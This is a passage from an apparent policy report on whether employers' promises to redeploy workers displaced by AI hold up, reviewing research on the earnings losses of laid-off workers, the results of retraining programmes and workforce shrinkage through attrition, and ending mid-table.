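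The study then followed individual earnings in Social Security records from the early 1980s. Industries patent at different times, so an insurance clerk may face many new relevant inventions while a clerk at a haulage company does not. The study compares such workers after accounting for their past earnings and for trends in each industry and occupation.

Over five years, earnings grew 2.5 percentage points less for workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology than for workers with median exposure. The more exposed workers were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to lose their job involuntarily. The losses were similar for manual and office workers, and a degree gave no protection.

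The records don't show layoffs directly, so Kogan and colleagues counted a job loss as involuntary when a worker changed employer and the change in their earnings was among the worst 20%. If an employer moved someone to a lower-paid job, that would not count as a job loss, though the pay cut would appear in the earnings figures. The patents also don't show whether a worker's own employer used the invention. The American study therefore provides weaker evidence than the Dutch one about what firms do, but better evidence about what happens to people in a given kind of work.

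Kogan and colleagues found that when labour-augmenting technology arrived, employment and wages in the affected occupations rose, as optimists would predict, but the people already in those jobs did worse. Their earnings grew 1.3 percentage points less. For the best-paid 5%, earnings growth was 4.2 points lower, and they were 3.8 points more likely to lose their job. Kogan and colleagues think the technology made the most experienced workers' skills obsolete and that employers found newcomers who had the right skills.

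If they are right, growth alone won't make a firm keep its promise to redeploy workers. An insurer could expand after adopting AI, hire hundreds of people who know how to use it and still have no job for the person who was its best claims assessor ten years ago. Redeploying that person would depend on whether retraining cost less than hiring someone new.

In the early 20th century, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches. Kogan and colleagues cite a study by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, which found that women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations after the switches arrived. The finding does not show whether AT&T had offered the women this work, but it suggests that not every new job should be counted as a success.

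### AI chatbots in Denmark

The technologies discussed so far predate generative AI. The most detailed study linking its use to individual workers is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including software developers, customer-support staff, accountants and office clerks.

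One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used one every day or said it saved them a lot of time. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots neither cut nor added jobs relative to other workplaces, and their workers were no more likely to leave. The same was true when the employer had also paid for its own chatbot and trained people to use it. Young workers' employment did fall in these occupations, as it has in the United States, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

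Work did change within existing jobs. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% at workplaces that did nothing to promote it. These workers were not redeployed, because their jobs had not disappeared, but new tasks could reduce the need for redeployment if they fill the time that AI frees.

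Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. The chatbot may not explain all of that difference, since ambitious people may be quicker both to try new tools and to look for a better job. Too few people switched to affect the overall average.

The Danish result reveals more about employers' choices than a German one would, because Danish firms can dismiss people cheaply. Legal protection is probably not why workplaces with chatbots kept their staff. A simpler explanation is that chatbots had not yet removed enough work. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job.

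This makes the study a poor guide to what employers do once AI removes most of a job. Its records end in December 2024, a year and a half before Dimon said that AI had cut jobs by as much as 40% in parts of JPMorgan. After cuts that large, giving everyone a few new tasks isn't enough, and some people will need a different job. The Danish employers had hardly begun to decide what to do with such workers.

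## What losing the job costs those who are not redeployed

Most people who lose a long-held job find another one, but for ten years or more they usually earn less than they would have if they had kept the old job. Economists have measured these losses mainly by following people through mass layoffs. Their studies cover layoffs of all kinds, so they show what workers can lose when their employer fails to redeploy them, but they don't isolate the effect of AI.

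### Earnings in the years after a layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), a model for later research on job loss, used Pennsylvania earnings records to follow people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, while the firm was in decline. Over the long term, these workers lost an average of 25% of their earnings each year. The loss varied little by age or sex, and more by local job market and former industry. Earnings also began to fall before people left, so comparing their later pay with their last year's pay at the firm would understate the loss.

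Pennsylvania had an unusually deep recession in the early 1980s. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to cover good times as well as bad. It mainly studied men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who left as the firm cut its workforce by at least 30%. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less in the first year than they would have otherwise, and still earned about 10% less 10 to 20 years later. For men who lost their jobs in recessions, the loss was 39% in the first year and 15–20% 10 to 20 years later.

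Davis and von Wachter estimate that American employers were making about 9 million layoffs a quarter at the time, and think many of these, perhaps most, caused little financial hardship. People with established jobs suffer the large losses, and they also have the most reason to rely on a redeployment promise.

To check whether employers had dismissed people whose pay would have lagged anyway, von Wachter and two other economists compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at firms that did not. This comparison doesn't depend on whom the employer chose to dismiss, and it gave very similar estimates of the cost of losing a job.

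Earnings losses vary widely between countries. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) measured them the same way in seven European countries. Five years after a mass layoff, earnings were 11–12% lower in Sweden, Denmark and France, 22% lower in Austria, 24% lower in Portugal, 28% lower in Italy and 33% lower in Spain. The gap is wide mainly because many southern Europeans stayed out of work. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15–25% of people who lost their jobs in 2010 had still not found another five years later.

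Estimates of lost earnings depend almost as much on the comparison group as on the country. Bertheau and colleagues found that their estimates could double if they compared displaced workers only with people who stayed at the same employer throughout. Jacobson and colleagues used such a comparison group, which may partly explain their high figure. This stricter comparison is useful for judging redeployment because it shows what people earn when their employer keeps them for years, as a redeployment promise implies. But people who stay that long tend to have jobs that are going well, so the comparison probably overstates how much a kept promise would save the average worker.

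### Why pay stays low

Lower earnings can come from working less or from earning less per hour. Most American records don't distinguish between the two, but employers in Washington State have to report hours. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) used these reports to follow people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with the same employer. In the first year, nearly all of the loss in earnings came from working fewer hours. After five years, earnings were still 16% lower, and about 70% of that loss came from lower hourly pay.

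Displaced workers can earn less partly because their old employer paid more than others do for the same worker. Economists estimate this premium from how people's pay changes when they move between firms. In Washington, Lachowska and colleagues found that losing the premium explained only 17% of the fall in hourly pay, since 70% of displaced workers moved to employers that paid an equal or higher premium.

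The premium mattered far more in Germany. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2023) matched each displaced West German man with a similar man who did not lose his job in a mass layoff that year but could leave or lose it later. The displaced men's earnings fell by almost 30% at first and were still about 15% lower after ten years. Moves to lower-paying employers explained most of the fall in wages. In the seven-country study, the share of the wage loss explained by such moves ranged from 35% in Spain to 100% in Portugal.

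How much someone loses in this way depends on the pay premium at their old employer. Schmieder and colleagues found that displaced men from the highest-paying fifth of employers lost roughly a tenth of their wages, with little recovery, but found no lasting wage loss among those whose employers had paid the lowest premiums. Large workplaces have long tended to pay more, so staff at the big companies that make the best-known redeployment promises may lose more than most.

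Workers can also lose a good match with their employer. A person may be worth more to one employer than to another because their skills suit its needs, or because its internal pay rules reward them. Losing such a match explained 57% of the fall in hourly pay in Washington. The remaining 26% covers everything else, including lost seniority and any stigma from being laid off. In a 1992 draft of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues already suspected that the employment relationship itself had value, because people lost a lot even when they found new jobs at similar firms.

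A third reason is that employers may no longer want the worker's skills. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online job vacancies to measure how technology had changed each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require move to occupations where their skills are still useful but the pay is lower.

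The 45% is compatible with the Washington percentages because Braxton and Taska divide up the loss by its causes, while Lachowska and colleagues divide it by what the worker lost. If new software makes an accounts clerk's expertise obsolete and her next employer pays her less, technology caused the loss, and what she lost may be a good match with her old employer.

Time out of work adds to the loss of pay. West German men who found a new job immediately took a pay cut of about 5%, most of which later disappeared. For those out of work for one to three months, the cut was about 10% at first and 6% after five years. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the men who were hired quickly and those who weren't.

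### Which losses a move inside the firm avoids

A worker redeployed within the same firm spends no time out of work. The worker also keeps the employer's pay premium, unless the new job is on a lower pay scale, as Kaiser's agreement with its unions eventually allows.

Redeployment probably preserves only part of a good match. Workers keep their seniority and their knowledge of the firm's customers and colleagues, but they lose the close fit between their skills and their old job. None of these studies measures the two parts separately, so the 57% in Washington is an upper limit on how much of the wage loss redeployment could prevent by preserving the match.

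Redeployment does not restore the value of obsolete skills. A claims processor whose work AI has taken over needs new skills to earn the same amount, whether she stays at the same company or moves to another. If she doesn't learn them, her employer can keep her only by moving her to a job that is worth less to it or by paying her more than her work is worth.

Kogan and colleagues found in the American patent data that labour-saving technology predicts lower earnings as well as more job loss, so it may also harm people who keep their jobs.

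Staying also protects workers less when the whole firm is in trouble. Davis and von Wachter report that the estimated cost of job loss is somewhat smaller when researchers compare displaced workers with colleagues who stayed, because those colleagues' earnings suffered too.

### The cost to a worker on $60,000

To express 20 years of lower earnings as one figure, Davis and von Wachter calculate a present value, which gives less weight to losses further in the future. They reduce the weight by 5% a year:

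total loss = loss in year 1 + (loss in year 2) / 1.05 + (loss in year 3) / 1.05² + … + (loss in year 20) / 1.05¹⁹

For a worker who earned $60,000, a 10% loss in the eleventh year is $6,000 but adds only about $3,700 to the total. The men in the study lost an average of 1.71 years of their previous pay, or $102,600 for this worker. The total depends heavily on the national unemployment rate in the year they lost their jobs.

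| Unemployment rate | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss for a worker on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $93,600 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $94,800 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 |

Across all years with unemployment below 6%, the average loss was 1.4 years of pay, half the average for years when unemployment was 8% or more. Women lost an average of 1.5 years of pay. Men in their thirties lost the least, 1.2 years. Men aged 51 to 60 lost 1.8 years of pay in only ten years, or 24% of what they would have earned in that time.

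These losses can be much larger than the employer's savings. In the invented call centre described earlier, the firm saved $45,000 for each worker it laid off in breach of its promise. If those workers earned $60,000 and suffered the average loss, each would lose more than twice what the firm saved, and the $15,000 in severance would cover about 15% of that loss. Redeployment would not have prevented the whole loss, but preventing about half would be enough to make it worth more to the worker than it cost the firm.

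Public benefits don't fill much of the gap either. Even in Germany, unemployment insurance replaces only about 25% of displaced workers' lost earnings, according to Schmieder and colleagues, because it covers time without work but not lower pay in the next job. Wage insurance addresses that lower pay by topping up workers' wages in the new job.

The figures also leave out damage to health. Davis and von Wachter cite research on men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, whose death rates rose by as much as 100% in the years just afterwards. The increase was smaller later, but if it lasted for the rest of their lives, the men would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Pennsylvania was a very bad case, but researchers have also found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance.

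In the Dutch study, workers already at a firm when it automated lost an average of 9% of one year's pay over five years, or $5,400 for someone on $60,000. The $102,600 loss is much larger, but it covers 20 years, and the Dutch average includes the many workers who kept their jobs.

If nine of every 100 incumbents left because of the automation and bore the whole loss, each would lose $60,000, or one year's pay. Nine is plausible, since the Dutch leaving rates suggest that automation caused at most about 12 extra departures per 100 incumbents. The American estimates imply a similar loss over the first five years after a layoff in good times, when workers lose about 25% of their pay in the first year and 18% in the third.

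### When many people lose their jobs at once

Displaced workers lose more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter estimate that their loss rises from 1.6 to 2.5 years of previous pay when unemployment rises from 5% to 9%. In Germany, short-term losses rose from 13% of earnings at the best point of the business cycle to 25% at the worst. This matters for AI because many employers might automate similar work at the same time. Displaced workers would then compete for the same vacancies, and firms cutting staff would have fewer jobs to offer their own workers.

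A recession differs from a wave of automation because many of the old jobs come back when demand recovers. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, November 2026) models automation directly. It assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of work and that a tenth of this has already happened. The remaining automation displaces 31.5% of the workforce however long it takes, so the model isolates the effect of speed. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

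Speed matters in the model because training places, instructors and advisers are limited. Displaced workers wait in a queue to retrain and find new work, and the number who succeed each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U / Z))

Here U is the queue and Z is the most people the system can place in a year, both as a percentage of the workforce. The 1.26 comes from American training records and means that, with no congestion, a worker takes about ten months on average to retrain and find work. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets Z at about 2.6%, equal to the peak rate of displacement on the slow path. On the fast path, displacement peaks at 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times Z.

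The formula gives these average waits if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up:

| Queue, as a share of the workforce | Share of the workforce placed per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

As the wait lengthens, more people choose retirement or disability benefits instead. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. Those who leave make up about 2.5% of the whole workforce on the slow path and 8.2% on the fast one. If the system can place only half as many people, the share of displaced workers who leave is 24% on the slow path and 45% on the fast one.

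Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to reproduce the 8%, based on a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers, so the figure is not a prediction. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it could not show whether those outside the labour force would stay there. The model itself produces the increase to 26%, but that result depends on a retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati assumed because nobody has measured it.

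In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce a year is roughly 4 million people. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, though most displaced workers find jobs without it. In the main scenario, the fast path is worthwhile only if the remaining automation raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. Training capacity could grow as demand rises, but growth of 5% a year lowers this threshold only to 6.5%. The assumed amount of automation has a larger effect, and the threshold falls to 3.8% if AI eventually automates 25% of work instead of 35%.

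In the model, redeployment also has a benefit that employers have little incentive to consider. At the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue for everyone else, which costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years' worth lost through that worker's own transition. Five years later, the cost to others is only 0.46 years. A firm that retrains its own staff with its own instructors keeps them out of the queue, but the benefit goes to the other workers in the queue. Firms mostly do not pay this cost of layoffs, just as they mostly do not pay for the lost sales in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, so they may redeploy fewer people than would be best for workers as a whole.

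It is too early to know how far losses from AI layoffs will follow these patterns. Most of these studies measure losses over five years, and that much time has not yet passed for anyone who lost a job to AI in 2025 or 2026. The published categories in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January 2026 survey do not separate automation from other reasons for abolishing a position, so researchers cannot use them to isolate losses from AI. Braxton and Taska's finding that workers lost most when technology had changed their old occupation gives some reason to expect larger losses than average. A laid-off claims processor can usually look for the same work at another insurer, but not if the other insurers have automated it too.

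## Whether retraining leads to better or safer work

Most redeployment promises depend on retraining, because a claims processor or a cashier can rarely move into a different kind of job without it. When an employer says that retraining works, it may mean that people finish the course, that they earn more afterwards, or that their next job is less likely to be automated. Any of these can be true without the others. Company training totals, such as Ingka's, don't show whether pay rose or the new work was safer from automation.

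Public programmes provide better evidence, because governments keep records on people who trained and on similar people who didn't. In the United States, most federally funded training comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which replaced the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Under both laws, local job centres help people look for work and pay for a minority of them to take a course. Most of these people are unemployed and many are poor, so their results may not apply to a bank's operations staff.

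### How many people finish

The most rigorous test of this training is a randomised trial described in Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Between November 2011 and April 2013, job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas enrolled more than 35,000 people and randomly assigned most of them to one of three groups. The first group could use every service, including funded training. The second could get personal advice, skills assessments and workshops, but no training money from the programmes for 15 months. The third could use only basic services such as job listings.

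Half of the people with access to funded training enrolled in a course within 30 months, and 39% completed one, so nearly four in five of those who enrolled finished. Finding work in the new field was a bigger problem than dropping out, as only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation got a job in it.

Out of every 100 people eligible for funded training, about 50 enrolled, 39 finished and roughly 20 found the kind of work they had trained for. At the same rates, about 80 of the 400 people in the hypothetical call centre would find such work. An employer should be able to do better than a job centre, because it controls the vacancies and can reserve one before the course begins. It loses that advantage if it only offers courses and leaves people to apply for whatever jobs come up.

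### Whether trainees earn more

In the trial, access to funded training made no clear difference to earnings. People with access tended to earn slightly less in the first year or so, when more of them were in class, and caught up only by the end of the 30 months. Mathematica Policy Research tentatively concludes that by then the training had cost both participants and taxpayers more than it had returned.

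But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because 41% of the people who could get advice but no training money enrolled in a course anyway, paying for it themselves or finding other funding. Access to funded training therefore raised enrolment by only nine percentage points. If a course increased a trainee's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, nine extra trainees per 100 people would raise the group's average by just $90, which is hard to tell apart from chance. The National Skills Coalition, an advocacy group, objected that the trial had not measured what training does for those who receive it. Mathematica Policy Research also calls its evidence on training inconclusive.

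Personal help had a clearer effect. Administrative records show that people who could get advice, assessments and workshops earned about $3,300, or 7%, more over three years than people limited to basic services. The trial's surveys showed a larger gain. Yet the people offered the extra services received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help. That is a surprisingly large gain for so little help, and some of it may come from the training certificates that more of them earned. Still, an employer might achieve as much by paying someone to guide displaced staff through its internal vacancies as by buying them a course.

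*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable estimate of training, based on records from the same federal programmes for 2012 to 2024. The paper rates occupations by how far AI could do their tasks. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common highly exposed occupations among trainees included customer-service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while movers and packagers had low exposure.

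Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupation and the same fifth of the exposure scale. The matching also considered age, sex, education, location and receipt of benefits. They found that among people from highly exposed occupations, trainees earned about $1,000 more a quarter than their counterparts before 2020, and $3,000 more in 2022 to 2024.

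An extra $12,000 a year is a large gain for people who had typically earned about $40,000, and selection may account for part of it. Caseworkers decide who can train, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes the choice partly a matter of chance. They also show that the paired workers had similar earnings beforehand. But people with equal past earnings may differ greatly in how hard they look for a better job, so caseworkers who favoured the most determined applicants could produce the same gain. The main analysis also covers only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, though relaxing this rule barely changed the results.

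The randomised trial is consistent with these figures. By this estimate, people from exposed occupations were gaining about $1,000 a quarter at the time of the trial, which would have raised the trial's average by only the $90 calculated above.

The source of the trainees' gains matters as much for redeployment as their size. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, and less to courses in skills that complement it. In the August 2025 version of their paper, which covers records up to 2023, people from exposed occupations gained an average of $1,470 a quarter from training. People who aimed for AI-intensive work gained about $1,040, or 29% less.

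Many employers, including Infosys, are taking the less rewarding approach by training staff in AI tools. Software companies and banks also have few jobs other than office jobs, so a worker moved from operations to compliance may remain about as exposed to AI as before. IKEA's owner can at least offer shop work. If exposed workers gain mainly by leaving exposed occupations, some may do better by changing employers than by being redeployed.

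Hyman and colleagues built an AI Retrainability Index, which ranks occupations by whether people who leave them and retrain move into more AI-intensive work at higher pay. In the August 2025 version, between 25% and 40% of occupations met that test, and legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked highest. But their exposure scores don't distinguish work that AI makes more valuable from work that AI will soon do alone. A former paralegal could earn more in an AI-intensive job for two years, then lose it when a better model can do the work.

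### The importance of timing

The large gains of 2022 to 2024 came when American employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more in such a market because firms consider applicants they would normally reject and need a way to choose between them. If this is right, retraining will help less when many firms automate at once and displaced workers outnumber vacancies.

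International evidence suggests the opposite. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed evaluations of programmes for the unemployed, including training, job-search help and subsidised work, and found that the programmes were more likely to show benefits in a recession. This may be because the unemployed then include many capable workers who need only a little help. But neither result is a reliable guide to a period in which AI keeps removing the same kinds of work.

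Card and colleagues also found that the average programme had almost no effect in the short run but a more positive effect two to three years after it ended. Programmes that built skills had larger average gains than others. The delay is a reason not to dismiss training because of weak early results, since people lose earnings while they study and often start at the bottom of a new field. It is also a reason for employers to be patient, because a company that reviews its retraining scheme after 12 months will see most of the costs and few of the benefits.

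The review found larger effects for people who had been unemployed for a long time. Workers who move straight from one job to another within a company have not been unemployed, so the average gain from public programmes may overstate how much a course would raise their pay. But given how much pay people usually lose after a layoff, keeping the old rate would often be success enough for a redeployed worker.

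### Programmes that choose their trainees

The best results from randomised trials come from sectoral programmes, which prepare people for particular jobs in one industry. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) examined trials of programmes for low-wage workers and found lasting earnings gains of 12% to 34%. Besides working more, participants moved into better-paid occupations in better-paying industries.

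One of these programmes, WorkAdvance, ran at four training providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that the trial randomly assigned 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013. It also reports that the effects of sectoral programmes can last beyond two years and in some cases grow after that.

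These programmes combine occupational training with coaching in workplace behaviour and practical support. They also screen applicants. Both the trainees and the comparison group passed the screening, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't show how the programmes would have worked for people turned away because they read poorly, had an unstable home life or seemed uninterested in the industry.

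Suppose a company removes 100 jobs and a sectoral programme accepts 30 of the workers, who go on to earn 20% more than they otherwise would. The programme can correctly report a 20% gain, but the average gain across all 100 workers is 6%, and 70 of them have received nothing. A redeployment promise usually covers everyone whose job goes, including people a training provider would reject. An employer could copy the sectoral model and get excellent results for the workers it selected, but it would still need another plan for the rest.

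Katz and colleagues think that much of the benefit in these trials comes from skills that other employers recognise, often with a certificate to prove it, and that firms probably provide too little of this training because they fear competitors will poach the trainees. For example, a course might cost $8,000 and make a worker worth $5,000 a year more to any employer in the industry. If her employer keeps her pay the same, it recovers the money in just over a year and a half. But a competitor that paid nothing for the course can offer her a $4,000 raise the day she finishes it and still gain $1,000 a year.

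A firm can avoid this risk by teaching skills that are useful only to itself, such as how to use its internal software and procedures. That training may be enough to redeploy a worker, but it gives her little protection if the company later lays her off. If a no-layoff promise lasts only two years, she could end up with skills that no other employer wants. Firms therefore often take the most risk when they fund the training that is most useful to workers.

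### Whether the new job is safer

A worker who earns more may still be in a job that is exposed to automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examines this exposure using more than 23 million records of people who used the federal programmes between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5% of them received any training. The others mostly got job matching and career advice, so the main results describe the whole system rather than training in particular.

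Jacobs and Canedy gave each person a score on what they call the Retrainability Index:

score = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

W is the change in wages between the months before the programme and the year after it. C is the change in how much routine mental work the person's job involves, and M is the change in how much routine manual work it involves. Each is on a scale from −1 to 1. More routine work lowers the score because it has been the easiest to automate.

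Take an invented office clerk who becomes a medical assistant. Her wage measure rises by 0.10, her routine mental work falls by 0.20 and her routine manual work rises by 0.04:

0.5 × 0.10 − 0.25 × (−0.20) − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.09

A score of 0.09 would put the clerk in the top quarter. The median was 0.01, so the typical participant's position hardly changed. A score close to zero can also result from a trade-off. If the clerk had instead taken a job with the same pay rise, no change in routine mental work and 0.20 more routine manual work, she would have scored exactly zero. But most people near the middle had small changes on every measure. About 27% went back to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry, and many who changed occupation moved to work that was about as routine as before.

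Results varied more by age and circumstances than by whether someone had trained:

| Group | Share with a score above zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Received no formal training | 58% | 0.04 |
| Received formal training | 61% | 0.06 |
| Registered apprentices | 71% | 0.05 |
| In the programme for dislocated workers | 49% | 0.01 |
| Still employed but under notice | 49% | 0.01 |
| Aged 15–19 | 75% | 0.12 |
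| Aged 60–64 | 47% | 0.02 |

People under notice of dismissal are the closest match to employees with a redeployment promise, since they still have a job but know it is ending. Fewer than half of them improved their position, partly because they had more to lose. Someone with 20 years at an insurer may struggle just to match her old salary, while a teenager who has earned very little will gain from almost any steady job.

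Low past earnings can also make training look more effective than it is. People often enrol just after a setback such as a cut in hours, and their pay would have partly recovered without a course. More than three-quarters of trainees had higher real earnings afterwards, but they had started out earning roughly half as much as people who did not train. When Jacobs and Canedy compared trainees with similar people who received no training, the trainees scored 0.009 lower.

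This small negative result doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains that Hyman and colleagues found in the same programmes, because the two studies measure different things. By the formula, the average trainee moved into slightly more routine work, especially routine manual work. The paper calls these changes improvements in one place, but its published averages match its scores only if a positive number means more routine work. The extra routine manual work lowers trainees' average score by about 0.0125 relative to people who did not train, enough to cancel a modest gain in pay.

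The same move into truck driving can count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. Truck driving was by far the most common occupation after training, with 16% of trainees, while customer service had been the most common before. A customer-service worker who becomes a truck driver has probably moved away from tasks that a chatbot can do, which Hyman and colleagues would count as lower exposure to AI. She has probably also taken on more routine manual work, which lowers her score in Jacobs and Canedy's study. She has also entered the occupation that Jamie Dimon used as his example of mass displacement, because of self-driving trucks. Whether retraining has made her job safer depends on which technology and how many years are considered.

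Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that their index measures exposure to older automation, and that a person could move into less routine work and become more exposed to AI. For example, a warehouse worker who learned to write simple software would score well, although AI now writes much of this software. They based the index on routine work rather than AI exposure because AI had displaced few people before 2023, and because a high AI-exposure score may mean that the technology helps a worker.

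### Why the scores are probably too high

To calculate a score, Jacobs and Canedy needed a wage and an occupation from both before and after the programme. This excludes people who stayed unemployed after leaving, who had the worst outcomes. About 70% of recent participants had a job within a year of leaving. As a rough calculation, if 58% of those people improved their position and everyone without a job counts as a failure, the success rate falls from 58% to about 41%.

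Occupations were missing from so many records that only about 230,000 of the 23 million have a full score. Those records come disproportionately from places that keep better data and may also run better programmes. Jacobs and Canedy adjusted for differences in age, education, income and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for the quality of a local office. They also calculated a score based on industries instead of occupations, which covers nearly half of the records. By that score, only 48% of people without training and 58% of those with training improved their position. This measure is crude because it uses an average for the whole industry, and jobs within an industry can differ as much as those of a hospital's surgeons and filing clerks.

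Julian Jacobs, one of the two authors, is affiliated with Google DeepMind. An AI company might well prefer evidence that displaced workers can retrain easily, but this study found the opposite, so there is no obvious sign that the connection biased the results in the company's favor. According to the paper, its findings describe the American system as it operates now, not retraining in general. The government spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. AT&T budgeted about four times as much per person for its retraining plan.

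### Training tied to an employer

Apprentices did better than most other trainees. They spend much of their time at work, so they do not have to look for an employer after finishing a course. Compared with similar people, apprentices scored 0.038 higher, whereas trainees as a whole scored slightly lower. Customised training, which is also linked to an employer, had the same 71% success rate as apprenticeships.

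The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The comparison rests on only 1,483 pairs, and apprentices were more likely than other participants to have a job already and were younger, with an average age of 28 rather than 37. The apprentices' average score was barely higher than that of people with no training, so more of them gained but most gained little. On average, their work did not become less routine. On-the-job training, which also takes place at an employer, had a success rate of 61%, the same as training in general.

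A good redeployment programme would offer a real job with training attached, and apprenticeships are the closest thing to that in the American records. The German evidence also favours apprenticeships, since routine workers there moved up more often at firms that already trained apprentices. But in the United States, apprenticeships made up only 2% of the training under the federal programmes in 2023–24, and paid on-the-job training made up less than 10%.

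Companies' own academies and tuition benefits are harder to judge. In August 2025 Hyman and colleagues described the research on retraining for AI as "virtually nonexistent", and they left on-the-job training to future work. The training totals from Ingka, AT&T and Amazon have no comparison group, so they can't show what the courses achieved.

Comparing employees who took a company's courses with those who didn't is not enough to show whether the courses helped. The AT&T technician who earned a master's degree on nights and weekends was probably more ambitious than colleagues who never enrolled, and he might have found a better job without the company's help. A fairer test would use some element of chance. If 1,000 people applied for 500 places, the company could draw lots and compare all 500 winners, including those who dropped out, with all 500 losers. It would also need to keep track of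 people in both groups who left the company, because otherwise a trainee who left for a better job would look the same as one who was laid off.

A proper comparison would cost little relative to the training itself, but a company that runs one risks finding that the programme had no effect. Counting completed courses gives it good publicity without that risk.

### RAISE US

The largest new effort of this kind is RAISE US, a $500 million nonprofit started in June 2026. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, founded it with Eric Holcomb, the former Republican governor of Indiana. According to Boak, its anchor partners are Amazon, Microsoft, Bank of America, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. General Motors and Cisco are also involved. Several of these companies sell the technology that may displace workers, or have cut staff while adopting it.

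RAISE US plans to test programmes and incentives, at first with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It wants to connect schools more closely with employers so that laid-off workers can move into better-paid jobs, and it is considering corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people working. The emphasis on employers fits the evidence from apprenticeships and sectoral programmes. But a programme for people after a layoff is a substitute for redeployment, and a company could support it generously without keeping any of its displaced staff.

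Its $500 million budget equals about one year of federal spending on training vouchers, enough for 200,000 people at $2,500 each. That is a lot for a pilot, but far more people may need retraining. Boak cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs within five years. If only a tenth of those workers needed retraining, the budget would come to $200 per person. The money could do more good if it were used to find out which kinds of training work, so that governments and employers know what to pay for.

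To do that, RAISE US would have to commit in advance to reporting not just enrolment and completion, but also what participants earn several years later, what kind of work they do and how similar people fared without the programme. It has the expertise, since its advisers include the economists David Autor, Raj Chetty and Erik Brynjolfsson. Its partner states also hold unemployment-insurance records, which show what people earn each quarter, even after they change employers.

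## Who is left out of a no-layoff promise

A firm that shrinks through attrition can avoid layoffs without retraining or reassigning anybody. It can keep its no-layoff promise to every current employee while offering less and less work to everyone else.

### How fast a firm can shrink through attrition

Suppose 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and the firm replaces half of them. Its workforce then falls by 5% a year. After n years it has

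staff = starting staff × (1 − a × (1 − r))ⁿ

Here a is the share of staff who leave each year, r is the share of leavers whom the firm replaces, and n is the number of years. With a = 0.1, r = 0.5 and n = 5, the firm keeps 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of its original headcount, so it shrinks by about 23% without layoffs. The table applies the formula to a firm that starts with 1,000 people.

| Staff who leave each year | Share of leavers replaced | Staff after five years | People hired over five years |
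|---|---|---|---|
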